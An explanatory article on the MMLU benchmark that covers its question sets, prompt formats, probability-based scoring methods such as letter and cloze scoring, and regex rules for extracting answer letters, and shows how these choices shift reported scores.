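# The MMLU benchmark: format, answer extraction and scoring

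## What is MMLU and how does a model get a score on it?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of language models' academic and professional knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, one of them correct, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. For years developers quoted this score whenever they released a new model. Mai and Liang (2024) observed in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that MMLU featured prominently in the evaluation of practically every language model.

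Everyone who runs MMLU uses the same questions, but much of the rest of the procedure varies. A language model continues the text it is given, so whoever runs the test has to decide what text to give it, how to find an answer of A, B, C or D in the output, what to do when there isn't one, and how to combine the results from 57 subjects into one score. These decisions can shift a score by several points, occasionally by far more, and they can change which of two models scores higher.

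### The questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free material on the internet, much of it practice material for real exams. Professional Medicine uses practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and High School Psychology has questions similar to those in American Advanced Placement exams. Other questions come from university courses or from exercises for readers of Oxford University Press books. Unlike the other subjects, Moral Scenarios adapts items from an earlier dataset on moral judgement. Each question describes two short scenarios, and the four options are the possible combinations of judging each scenario wrong or not wrong.

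Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-form writing is hard to grade and has no standard metric, while correct letters are easy to count. They sorted the subjects into four groups. The question counts below are sums of the per-subject test question counts that EvalScope's *MMLU*, the documentation page of an open-source evaluation package, lists for the current release.

| Group | Subjects | Test questions | Some of the subjects |
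|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | philosophy, world religions, professional law |
| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | econometrics, sociology, US foreign policy |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 19 | 3,153 | abstract algebra, anatomy, machine learning |
| Other | 13 | 3,107 | nutrition, marketing, professional medicine |

The 57 subjects vary widely in size. Ten have exactly 100 test questions each, while Professional Law has 1,534, about 11% of the test. Professional Law, Moral Scenarios (895) and the catch-all subject Miscellaneous (783) together hold 23% of the questions. A model that is weak in law will therefore score lower if every question counts equally than if every subject does.

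MMLU has three sets of questions. The development set provides five solved examples per subject for the prompt. The validation set is for tuning settings, and only the test set counts towards the score. In the 2020 paper, the validation set has 1,540 questions and the test set has 14,079. Adding the 285 development questions (five for each of 57 subjects) gives 15,904, four fewer than the paper's stated total of 15,908.

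The files available for download contain slightly fewer questions than the paper reports. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), a study of how easily leaderboard rankings shift, gives a full count by subject, with 14,042 test questions and 285 development questions in total. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) puts the validation set at 1,531, which brings the total to 15,858, fifty fewer than in the paper. The 37 missing test questions are about a quarter of one percent of the test set, so they hardly affect a score. Recent evaluations that use the whole test usually have 14,042 questions. One exception is the version in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Its maintainers removed duplicate questions in January 2026, according to its documentation page, *MMLU*.

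In the same count, *When Benchmarks are Targets* finds that the correct answer is A for 3,222 questions, B for 3,462, C for 3,582 and D for 3,776. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and always answering D scores 26.9%. The imbalance is much larger in some subjects. D is correct for 102 of the 216 high school statistics questions but only 24 of the 223 human aging questions, so a model that always answered D would score 47% in the first subject and 11% in the second. A low score in a single subject can therefore reflect a model's preference for certain letters as much as a lack of knowledge.

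### The prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. Given an input text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To produce a longer text, software repeatedly runs the model, picks one token (often the most probable) and adds it to the prompt.

GPT-3, the main model in the 2020 paper, was a base model, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. Given a question, such a model may well continue with another question instead of an answer, because exam papers list one question after another. The original prompt therefore imitates a page from an exam book with the answers printed in, and stops where the next answer should go. Here is a complete prompt in that format, with one solved example. The final question is translated from the French version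 of the test.

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy.

Which of the following is the body cavity that contains the pituitary gland?
A. Abdominal
B. Cranial
C. Pleural
D. Spinal
Answer: B

In men, which of these structures lies at the neck of the bladder and surrounds the urethra?
A. The epididymis
B. The prostate
C. The scrotum
D. The seminal vesicles
Answer:
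```

The layout follows the original code, as reproduced in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The illustrations in the 2020 paper put the letters in round brackets instead. The subject line changes with the subject, and the most natural continuation after the last "Answer:" is a single letter.

A prompt with solved examples is called a few-shot prompt, and MMLU conventionally uses five examples. In anatomy, the other four come between the subject line and the pituitary question. They concern the hyoid bone, the trigeminal nerve, the pleura and a type of dental bite, and their answers are D, D, C and C. All 135 anatomy test questions get these same five examples. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the set for each subject so that everyone's results would be based on the same examples.

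The examples mainly show the model the form of an answer. Hugging Face explains that they make the model less likely to put its highest probability on a word that isn't one of the options. They also show it a little of the subject. Their correct answers are not balanced by letter. None of the five anatomy answers is A, and four of the five in high school statistics are D.

Including five examples can make a prompt long. In the version that EvalScope documents, prompts average about 3,200 characters, but the average ranges from under 1,000 in world religions to more than 14,000 in high school European history, where questions include passages from historical documents.

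Most people now use chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The exam-page format works less well for them. When Mai and Liang ran the standard prompt on Claude 3, Anthropic's chat model of early 2024, it replied in full sentences, and they had to add an instruction to answer with only a letter. Inspect Evals offers two versions of the test. It recommends the five-example format for base models. For chat models, it recommends a prompt with no examples and an instruction to reply with only the word "ANSWER", a colon and the letter.

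EvalScope's default prompt tells the model to think step by step, then give its answer in the same form on the last line. The reasoning a model writes before answering is called a chain of thought, and some chat models, known as reasoning models, are trained to write a long one every time. The original prompt left no room for one, so GPT-3 had to do any reasoning before it produced the first token after "Answer:". Scores with and without a chain of thought therefore measure somewhat different things, even when the questions and the model are identical.

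### From prompt to score

The software that runs the benchmark is called an evaluation harness. Two widely used ones are lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and HELM, from Stanford University. With any harness, a model gets its score in five stages.

1. The harness builds the prompt. It settles the wording, the number of examples and, for a chat model, the chat template: the fixed markers that wrap user and model turns in the text the model receives.
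2. The model produces an output, which can be either a set of probabilities for the next token or a written response. Access often decides which. Mai and Liang moved HELM's MMLU test from probabilities to written letters because many companies' interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, did not give out token probabilities.
3. The harness selects an answer from the output. In letter scoring, the original method, it takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model finds most probable as the next token. The alternative is generate-and-extract: the model writes a response, and an extraction rule, often a set of text patterns, searches it for the chosen option. A response in which the rule finds no option is an extraction failure.
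4. The harness compares the selected letter with the answer key and gives one point or none. Extraction failures usually get none, but that too is a decision somebody made.
5. The harness averages the points. It can pool all 14,042 questions (the micro-average) or work out the accuracy in each subject and take the plain mean of the 57 results (the macro-average).

The correct answer to the bladder question above is B, the prostate. A base model might give 41% probability to B, 12% to C, 6% to A and 5% to D, with the remaining 36% spread over other tokens such as "The". Letter scoring then selects B, and the model gets the point. It would also get the point if B had only 7%, each other letter had less, and "The" had 80%, because letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters.

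Suppose a chat model responds to the same question with "The prostate surrounds the urethra just below the bladder." The answer is correct but doesn't include an option letter. An extraction rule that looks for "ANSWER:" followed by a letter gives the response zero, while a rule that also recognises the text of an option gives it the point. If a model responds like this to one question in twenty, the choice of rule can change its final score by up to five percentage points.

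Real cases can be more extreme. On a sample of 200 test questions, Inspect Evals lists 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini run timed out after more than 100 questions. Until then, the model had worked through the problems in its responses instead of giving only the answer, and the scorer marked every response wrong. Random guessing in the required format would have scored about 25%. The zero is fairly harmless because nobody would take it for a measure of Gemini's knowledge, but a score that was three or four points too low for the same reason would look like an ordinary result.

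### The first results

The 2020 paper tested four sizes of GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question-answering datasets. It also gave two accuracy figures for people.

| Who or what answered | Score (%) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | arithmetic |
| GPT-3, three smaller sizes | 24.9 to 26.0 | letter scoring, few-shot prompt |
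| Crowd workers | 34.5 | people without special training took the test |
| GPT-3, largest size (175 billion parameters) | 43.9 | letter scoring, few-shot prompt |
| UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters) | 48.9 | word overlap between the model's text and the options |
| Experts | 89.8 | estimate |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about the same as random guessing, and the largest scored well above it. The largest model scored 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry. It also did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 learned facts more readily than procedures. Without any solved examples in the prompt, its overall score was about 37.7%.

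The last column shows that the two models' answers were determined differently. GPT-3's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability. UnifiedQA generated text, and its answer was the option that shared the most tokens with that text. The first comparison on MMLU therefore already used two different methods at stage three, and UnifiedQA's five-point lead reflects both the difference between the models and the difference between the methods. The size of the method's effect can't be worked out from these figures. UnifiedQA seems to have been sensitive to such details, since its accuracy fell by several percentage points when the input lacked an end-of-text marker, and the format of the Moral Scenarios questions hurt it badly. For GPT-3, changing the question format often made little difference.

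The human scores also need careful interpretation. Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored 34.5%, which shows how little of this material most people know. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, because no panel of experts took the test. For subjects built from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a human candidate at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess, and they then combined all the figures into one. The result is a reasonable rough target, but the method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place. It also doesn't describe any actual person, since it assumes a top law candidate for the law questions and a top medical candidate for the medical questions. Any claim that a model has passed "expert level" on MMLU depends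 on this estimate.

Models closed most of the gap within three years. The leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues kept alongside their code lists DeepMind's Gopher (2021) at 60.0% and its successor Chinchilla (2022) at 67.5%. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. The strongest models have since reached similar scores near the top of the scale, where errors in the answer key become a problem.

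Several other tests have similar names, but their scores are not interchangeable with MMLU's. MMLU-Pro has harder questions with up to ten options. Its test set has 12,032 questions according to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), and guessing scores 10% according to EvalScope's *mmlu pro*. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a sample of 100 original questions from each of the 57 subjects, which people rechecked by hand for errors. MMMLU (the third M is for "multilingual") is OpenAI's translation of MMLU's test questions into 14 languages.

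## How is an answer read from a model's probabilities?

Letter scoring, the original MMLU method, is one way to turn a model's probabilities into an answer. Other evaluation code applies different rules to the same kind of output, and the choice of rule can change which option counts as the model's answer.

### Four ways to select an option

Call the prompt x, and write P(t | x) for the probability that the model gives to token t coming directly after it. Letter scoring selects

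```
the letter L in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(L | x)
```

Greedy generation of a single token is stricter than letter scoring. The harness takes the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary and gives a point only if that token is the correct letter. Hugging Face illustrates the difference with an invented case in which the most probable next token is "Zygote" but the correct letter is the most probable of the four letters, so the model gets the point only under letter scoring. On the same prompt, greedy generation can't give a higher score than letter scoring, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. For base models given five solved examples, the two scores are usually close. In Hugging Face's 2023 runs of eight such models, they were never more than 2.5 points apart, even though the prompts differed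 slightly.

Answer-text scoring compares the full texts of the options. An option's text a usually has several tokens, a1 to am, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs:

```
log P(a | x) = log P(a1 | x) + log P(a2 | x, a1) + ... + log P(am | x, a1, ..., am-1)
```

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how lm-evaluation-harness, which they maintain, computes this.

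1. The harness appends the option's text to the prompt, leaving off the last token, since nothing after that token needs predicting.
2. It runs the model once. A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position of its input simultaneously, so a single run gives the probability of every token in the option.
3. It adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens.
4. It does the same for the other options and selects the one with the highest sum.

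This can take four runs per question, or 56,168 for the whole test. Letter scoring takes one run per question, or 14,042 in total, because all four letters are candidates for the same next token.

The prompt for answer-text scoring may or may not list the options. If it doesn't, the method is cloze scoring. A cloze prompt for the anatomy question in the previous section would end like this:

```
Question: In men, which of these structures lies at the neck of the bladder and surrounds the urethra?
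Answer:
```

The harness then compares the log-probabilities of "The epididymis", "The prostate", "The scrotum" and "The seminal vesicles". The four options never appear together in the prompt, so "these structures" refers to nothing. This matters little here, but it makes an option such as "none of the above" meaningless, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, their proposed standard for evaluating language models.

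### Correcting for length and for common wording

Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the plain sum of log probabilities favours short answers. If a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of about 11%, and a one-token answer at 15% scores higher. Common wording also raises an answer's probability. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model is more likely to produce "Bathtub" than "Whirlpool bath" whatever the question is. Three corrections are in general use.

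```
plain sum:        log P(a | x)
per token:        log P(a | x) / number of tokens in a
per character:    log P(a | x) / number of characters in a
prior-corrected:  log P(a | x) - log P(a | u)
```

In the last line, u is a prompt without the question, often just "Answer:". The subtraction measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, a quantity known as pointwise mutual information. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) gave another reason for such a correction. A model may split the probability of the right concept between "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is among the options, its score is too low because the harness does not count the probability of "PC".

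Supporters of the two length corrections disagree about whether the choice between them matters. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* rejects the per-token version because its result depends on how a model's tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits each answer. The harness divides by the number of bytes instead, which for plain English text is the same as the number of characters. It reports this accuracy as "acc_norm", next to "acc" for the plain sum. Gu and colleagues reply that the correction only has to rank the options for one model, which uses the same tokeniser throughout. That is true, but EleutherAI's objection still matters when models are compared, because two models could give identical probabilities to all four texts and select different options only because their tokenisers split the words differently.

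*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* reports that dividing by length often overcorrects, creating a bias towards longer answers. A likely reason is that the later tokens of a long answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises its average. The paper proposes an alternative, Bayesian accuracy, which computes the probability of each option using an explicit assumption about how probable each answer length is. It needs no extra runs of the model, and across the paper's benchmarks it showed less length bias than either the plain sum or the length-corrected score.

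The choice of correction matters fairly little on MMLU. Gu and colleagues ran cloze scoring on 15 base models with all four formulas. The average accuracy was 39.5% with the plain sum, 41.9% per token, and 42.2% both per character and with the prior correction. The prior correction was best for eight models, mostly the weaker ones, and the per-character version was best for the other seven. The choice matters much more on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, where the same models averaged 33.0% with the plain sum and 54.1% with the prior correction.

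### A worked example

Suppose a model gives these next-token probabilities after an ordinary MMLU prompt: A 0.20, B 0.10, C 0.25, D 0.05 and "The" 0.40. The harness also runs a cloze prompt for the same question and scores the four answer texts. The example below applies each rule to this output, using invented numbers.

| Quantity | A | B | C | D | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | C |
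| Summed log-probability of the text | −6 | −9 | −8 | −10 | A |
| Number of tokens | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | |
| Log-probability per token | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −2.5 | B |
| Number of characters | 15 | 36 | 40 | 20 | |
| Log-probability per character | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.50 | C |
| Log-probability without the question | −7 | −11 | −10 | −15 | |
| Increase due to the question | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | D |

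Greedy generation produces "The" instead of an option letter, so the model gets no point, whichever option is correct. Each of the four options is selected by at least one of the other rules.

Option A has the highest sum largely because it is short. Option B has nine tokens, perhaps because it contains rare technical words that the tokeniser splits into pieces. The later pieces of such words are easy to predict, so B has the best average per token. C is slightly longer than B in characters but consists of common words with one token each, and it has the best average per character. D is an unusual phrase that the model would hardly ever produce unprompted. The question makes D about 150 times (e^5) more probable, a much larger increase than for any other option.

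The rules seldom disagree this much on real questions. But two rules with similar average scores can still select different options, because they can get different questions right.

### "A" and " A" are different tokens

In letter scoring, the harness looks up the probability of a token, and most tokenisers have at least two tokens for each letter, one for the bare letter and one for the letter with a space in front. In the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. They look the same to a reader, but the model gives them separate probabilities.

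After "Answer:" the usual continuation is a space and a letter, which the tokeniser combines into one token. A model might give " C" a probability of 0.25 and the bare "C" only 0.0004. Code that looks up the four bare letters would compare four tiny probabilities, and the largest might belong to A. The code would then record A although the model favoured C, and the output would not show the error.

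A harness can avoid this in two consistent ways. It can end the prompt at the colon and look up " A", " B", " C" and " D", or end the prompt with a space after the colon and look up the bare letters. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found both methods in published work and compared them on the whole MMLU test with 15 open models, without solved examples. Looking up the letter together with its space raised every model's score by between 0.1 and 2.5 points, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of the 15. The choice of method also changed which model ranked first.

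| Model | Space in the prompt (%) | Space in the letter token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 |

This is probably because a separate space followed by a bare letter is rare in the text that models learn from, since tokenisers normally join the two. One of the paper's control conditions supports this explanation. When the option labels were numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% both ways, because its tokeniser always separates a space from a digit, which makes the two prompts identical. Solved examples reduced this model's gap from 2.5 points to 1.9. The model's probabilities also matched its accuracy more closely when the space was part of the letter token, with an average mismatch of 0.5 percentage points instead of 2.6.

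Harnesses handle this problem differently. Biderman and colleagues' lm-evaluation-harness moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Gu and colleagues also put a space before each label in the list of options, so that the " A" in the list and the " A" after "Answer:" are the same token. The one direct test, in *Mind the Gap*, doesn't support adding the extra spaces in the list. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.25% with them and 63.93% without.

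### Why small base models do better without the letters

To do well under letter scoring, a model has to identify the right option, connect it to its letter, and give that letter a high probability. A weak base model often fails to connect letters to options. Its letter probabilities then have little to do with the question, and it scores about 25% however much of the subject it has learned. Cloze scoring removes the letters, so the model only has to give the words of the right answer a higher probability than those of the wrong ones.

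The clearest evidence comes from OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, which Gu and colleagues developed at the Allen Institute for AI. They tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ten multiple-choice tests in both formats, with five solved examples. These are some of the MMLU results, with the per-character correction for cloze scoring. The number before the B in a model's name gives its parameters in billions.

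| Base model | Letter scoring (%) | Cloze scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Eight of the 15 models scored between 25% and 30% with letters and between 31% and 42% without them. Falcon-7B scored barely higher than the much smaller Pythia-1B with letters, but 11 points higher with cloze scoring. The cloze results reflect more than which answers sound plausible in general, since Pythia-6.7B still scored 37.9% with the prior correction, which subtracts that general plausibility.

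The Allen Institute's OLMo-7B-0424 is the same size as its earlier OLMo-7B, but scored about 2 points higher under cloze scoring and 26 points higher under letter scoring. The institute announced the newer model as "A 24 point improvement on MMLU". The small cloze gain suggests that a large part of the improvement was in using the format and a much smaller part in knowledge of the subjects. Gu and colleagues also tested the newer model repeatedly during its training. Its letter score on the validation questions stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. After that, the cloze score levelled off and the letter score overtook it.

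Size alone doesn't determine when a model acquires this skill. StableLM2-1.6B has it, but Falcon-7B, with more than four times as many parameters, does not.

Cloze scoring changes both the prompt and the texts that the harness compares, so the table's two columns differ in both. Biderman and colleagues isolated the second change by keeping the options in the prompt and scoring either the letters or the answer texts. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with texts, a ten-point difference due only to how the answer was read. Falcon-7B did better with texts, scoring 29.1% against 25.4% with letters. That gain is far smaller than its 14 points in OLMES, which suggests that a weak model benefits mainly when the list of options is also removed. The comparison with OLMES is loose, though, because Biderman and colleagues used neither solved examples nor a length correction.

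For MMLU, OLMES recommends running both the letter and cloze formats and reporting the higher score. It specifies a fixed set of five examples, the per-character correction for cloze scoring, and the macro-average over the 57 subjects. This gives usable results for both half-trained small models and finished large ones, but it puts two different measurements on the same scale. Falcon-7B gets 42.1% from cloze scoring, and StableLM2-1.6B gets 40.4% from letters. Falcon-7B leads by 5 points if both use cloze scoring and trails by 12 if both use letters, so its 1.7-point lead under OLMES means very little. Gu and colleagues mark which scores come from the letter format, and anyone who quotes the scores should include that information.

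### How the format made ARC look harder

Evaluators have nearly always listed the options in MMLU prompts. On ARC, a set of school science questions, many used cloze scoring, which leaves the options out of the prompt, for years before they switched to listing them. The switch shows how much presentation can matter for strong models too. ARC is divided into an Easy part and a Challenge part, which contains the questions that two simple baselines, one using text retrieval and one using word co-occurrence, both got wrong.

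Borchmann (2025), in *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, argued that much of the apparent difficulty of the Challenge questions came from not showing models the alternatives. Some questions make sense only as comparisons. For example, "puppy" is the right answer to a question about which option has the greatest mass if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. In Borchmann's analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 31% of the Challenge questions and 21% of the Easy ones as hardly answerable without seeing the other options.

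| Model | Challenge, options hidden (%) | Challenge, options shown (%) | Easy, options hidden (%) | Easy, options shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 93 | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 95 | 83 | 99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Showing the options raised every model's Challenge score, by up to 35 points, and reduced the gap between the two parts, from 20 points to 5 for Llama 3.1 70B. It also changed the ranking. Mixtral 8x7B was the best of these three models with the options hidden and the worst, by 8 points, with them shown.

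Borchmann concludes that the difficulty was mainly an artefact of the method. This is convincing for the absolute scores, but the smaller gap between Easy and Challenge scores is weaker evidence, because two scores close to 100% can't be far apart. The Challenge questions are still harder. Llama 3.1 70B's error rate was roughly twice as high on Challenge questions as on Easy ones with the options hidden (36% against 16%), and more than three times as high with the options shown (7% against 2%). Borchmann's comparison also changes the scored text from a full answer to a letter, so comparative questions account for only part of the improvement.

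Developers seldom said which format they used. In the preprint version of *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) reran their models with the answer options hidden and with them shown, and checked which score was closer to the published one. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B. The reruns gave 57.4% and 64.2% with the options hidden, and 79.6% and 91.3% with them shown. The newer model was therefore about 7 or 12 points better when both were tested in the same format, and the rest of the reported 35.5-point gain came from the change of format.

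Borchmann recommends showing the options for MMLU too, as most evaluators already do. Evaluators still use cloze scoring for base models on other tests. For example, *MIRA*, a November 2026 paper on recurrent language models, evaluates them on ARC with the options hidden and the per-character correction applied.

### For and against allowing only four letters

In the worked example, the four letters together had 60% of the probability, but letter scoring would have treated the model the same way if their total had been 1%.

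The main argument for ignoring every token except the answer letters is that this tests knowledge separately from the ability to follow a format. Borchmann points out that it gives meaningful results even for unfinished base models. Every question gets an answer, and no rule is needed to extract a letter from a paragraph, so there are no extraction failures. Single letters also need no correction for length. Hugging Face adds that, for fairness, one could choose the method with the highest average score across all models, because it best shows what they can do. In its comparison, that method was letter scoring.

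Hugging Face also gives the main objection, that restricting the choice to four letters helps a model, perhaps too much if the model is weak. A model that would have written "Zygote" gets credit for an answer it would not have given. A model whose letter probabilities are random still scores about 25%, but it could score close to zero under greedy generation. Biderman and colleagues consider written answers the better guide to practical performance, because users receive the model's text and never see the ranking of the four letters.

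The evidence is mixed on whether a low total probability for the four letters means the score is unreliable. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues confirm that base models put probability on tokens outside the given options, but find that moving more of it onto the options doesn't reliably lead to more correct answers. The total is still worth recording because it distinguishes a model that was about to answer with a letter from one that was about to write something else.

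These objections matter less for base models than for chat models. Letter scoring is reproducible and takes little compute for a base model that can handle the format, and hardly anyone uses such a model to answer questions directly. Many chat models begin their answers with ordinary words, and the most probable letter at the start can differ from the one the model eventually gives. Letter scoring also prevents a reasoning model from reasoning before it answers, and it is impossible when a company withholds token probabilities.

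## How is an answer letter extracted from written text?

When a model answers in writing, the harness has to find the chosen letter in the response. People find this easy. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), four readers of the same 200 responses agreed almost perfectly on the intended answers. Software has more trouble because it usually looks for fixed strings of characters, and models can express the same choice in many ways.

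### From the instruction to the letter

Generate-and-extract takes six steps.

1. The prompt asks for a particular form of answer. Inspect Evals asks for only "ANSWER:" and a letter, which its maintainers call "Simple Evals style", after simple-evals, OpenAI's published evaluation code. The usual MMLU-Pro prompt tells the model to reason first and finish with "The answer is (X)".
2. The model writes a response, up to a token limit. If the prompt doesn't ask for a chain of thought, Inspect Evals allows 16 tokens by default, so a model that starts by explaining usually runs out before it reaches a letter. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small models, allows 8,192 tokens on MMLU-Pro.
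3. The harness cleans the text. Chat models often write the answer in bold, which puts asterisks around it, or in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which \boxed{C} draws a frame around the C. The harness can delete these marks or use patterns that tolerate them. It can also delete a reasoning model's chain of thought and search only what follows.
4. The harness tries its patterns in a fixed order and stops at the first one that matches.
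5. If that pattern matches in several places, the harness takes either the first match or the last.
6. If no pattern matches, the harness uses a fallback. This can be a looser pattern, a random option or another model. Without a fallback, the response is an extraction failure.

When a model corrects itself, the first and last matches can differ. In the response "The answer is B. Wait, that ignores the sign. The answer is D." the first match is B and the last is D. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, take the last match for this reason, and so does *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025). However, a base model may go on to write and answer another question, in which case the last match is the answer to that question.

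According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters*, an extraction rule in the harness is a chain of filters. A typical chain applies a pattern and then take_first, a filter that keeps the first of the model's responses to a question, rather than the first match within a response. A task can run several chains on the same responses, and the results table then has a separate row for each. One run of a model can therefore produce two different MMLU scores, so a quoted score should come with the name of its extraction rule.

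### What the common rules accept

Most extraction rules use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Here are four of them.

```
answer is \(?([A-J])\)?            MMLU-Pro, first pattern
.*[aA]nswer:\s*([A-J])             MMLU-Pro, second pattern
(\([A-D]\))                        flexible-extract
[^a-zA-Z0-9]([A-D])[^a-zA-Z0-9]    last-extract
```

[A-J] matches any one capital letter from A to J, and the harness returns the text matched by the part inside plain round brackets. A bracket after a backslash matches an actual bracket in the response. A question mark makes the character before it optional, and \s* allows any amount of space. The first pattern therefore accepts both "answer is C" and "answer is (C)". In the last pattern, [^a-zA-Z0-9] matches any character that is not a letter or digit, so the capital has to stand alone.

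MMLU-Pro's patterns run to J because its questions have up to ten options. If neither pattern matches, the evaluator picks a random option, according to the *MMLU-Pro* paper (2024). But *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice tests, quotes MMLU-Pro's evaluation protocol as using a different fallback, the last standalone capital from A to J. That letter is often the model's real answer, whereas a random choice is usually wrong. However, the pattern also matches the pronoun "I", which is then read as option I. *ABCD* replaces this fallback by comparing the last sentence of the response with the texts of the options, which it needed to do only once in all its runs on MMLU-Pro.

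For MMLU with a chain of thought, lm-evaluation-harness offers two extraction rules, strict-match and flexible-extract. In the version that Jo and colleagues print, strict-match looks for "The answer is", "The answer:" or "The final answer:" and returns the rest of the line except its last character. This works if the line ends with a full stop right after the answer, so "The answer is (C)." gives "(C)". Without the full stop, "The answer is C" gives nothing, because the rule removes the C. If another sentence follows on the same line, the rule returns it along with the letter, and the result matches no option.

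Flexible-extract looks for a letter in round brackets near the end of the response. Jo and colleagues report that the original implementation tends to pick up the last capital letter from any text, so they wrote last-extract, which accepts only a standalone A, B, C or D. But their pattern requires a character on each side of the letter, so it misses the C in a response that ends with "Answer: C".

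Inspect Evals has the strictest requirement and marks invalid output as wrong. In its five-example version, the instruction specifies "ANSWER:" in capitals, but the solved examples use "Answer: D". On 200 sampled questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% without examples and 54.5% with them. Both scores are far too low to reflect what the model knows, and the examples probably helped mainly by showing it how short the answer should be.

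Other evaluators write longer lists of patterns. Molfese and colleagues read samples of their models' output and tuned 18 patterns to match it. The parser in *LFM2 Technical Report* first checks whether any of the last five lines begins with a letter and a mark, such as "A." or "A)". It then tries "answer is (X)", letters in brackets, "choice X" or "option X", and finally looser forms. It makes an exception for "A: Let's think step by step", where "A" is short for "answer". *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) added its own parsing rules to an existing chain-of-thought version of MMLU and applied both strict and flexible extraction. Two groups can therefore appear to run the same task but use different rules to extract the answers.

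### A worked response

Suppose a model writes this:

```
Option B looks right at first. But the **correct answer is: C**. Vitamin A is not involved.
```

A reader sees at once that the answer is C. The rules disagree.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First standalone capital from A to D | B | "Option B" comes first |
| "answer is" directly followed by a letter | nothing | a colon comes before the C |
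| The same pattern with an optional colon | C | the pattern now reaches the letter |
| Last letter in round brackets | nothing | the response has no bracketed letter |
| Last standalone capital from A to D | A | "Vitamin A" comes last |

Strict-match finds no answer in this response, and neither do MMLU-Pro's first two patterns. MMLU-Pro's result then depends on its fallback. Taking the last capital letter gives A, while a random choice could give any option. A failed extraction shows up in the output, but this A looks like any other answer, so nobody would notice the mistake without reading the response.

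A longer list of patterns isn't necessarily more reliable. None of the 18 patterns that Molfese and colleagues print would match the C, because they allow a line break but not a space after "is:", and they don't allow asterisks after the letter. If the LFM2 parser's "answer is" patterns don't allow a colon, it might return B, because the next pattern that applies is "option X".

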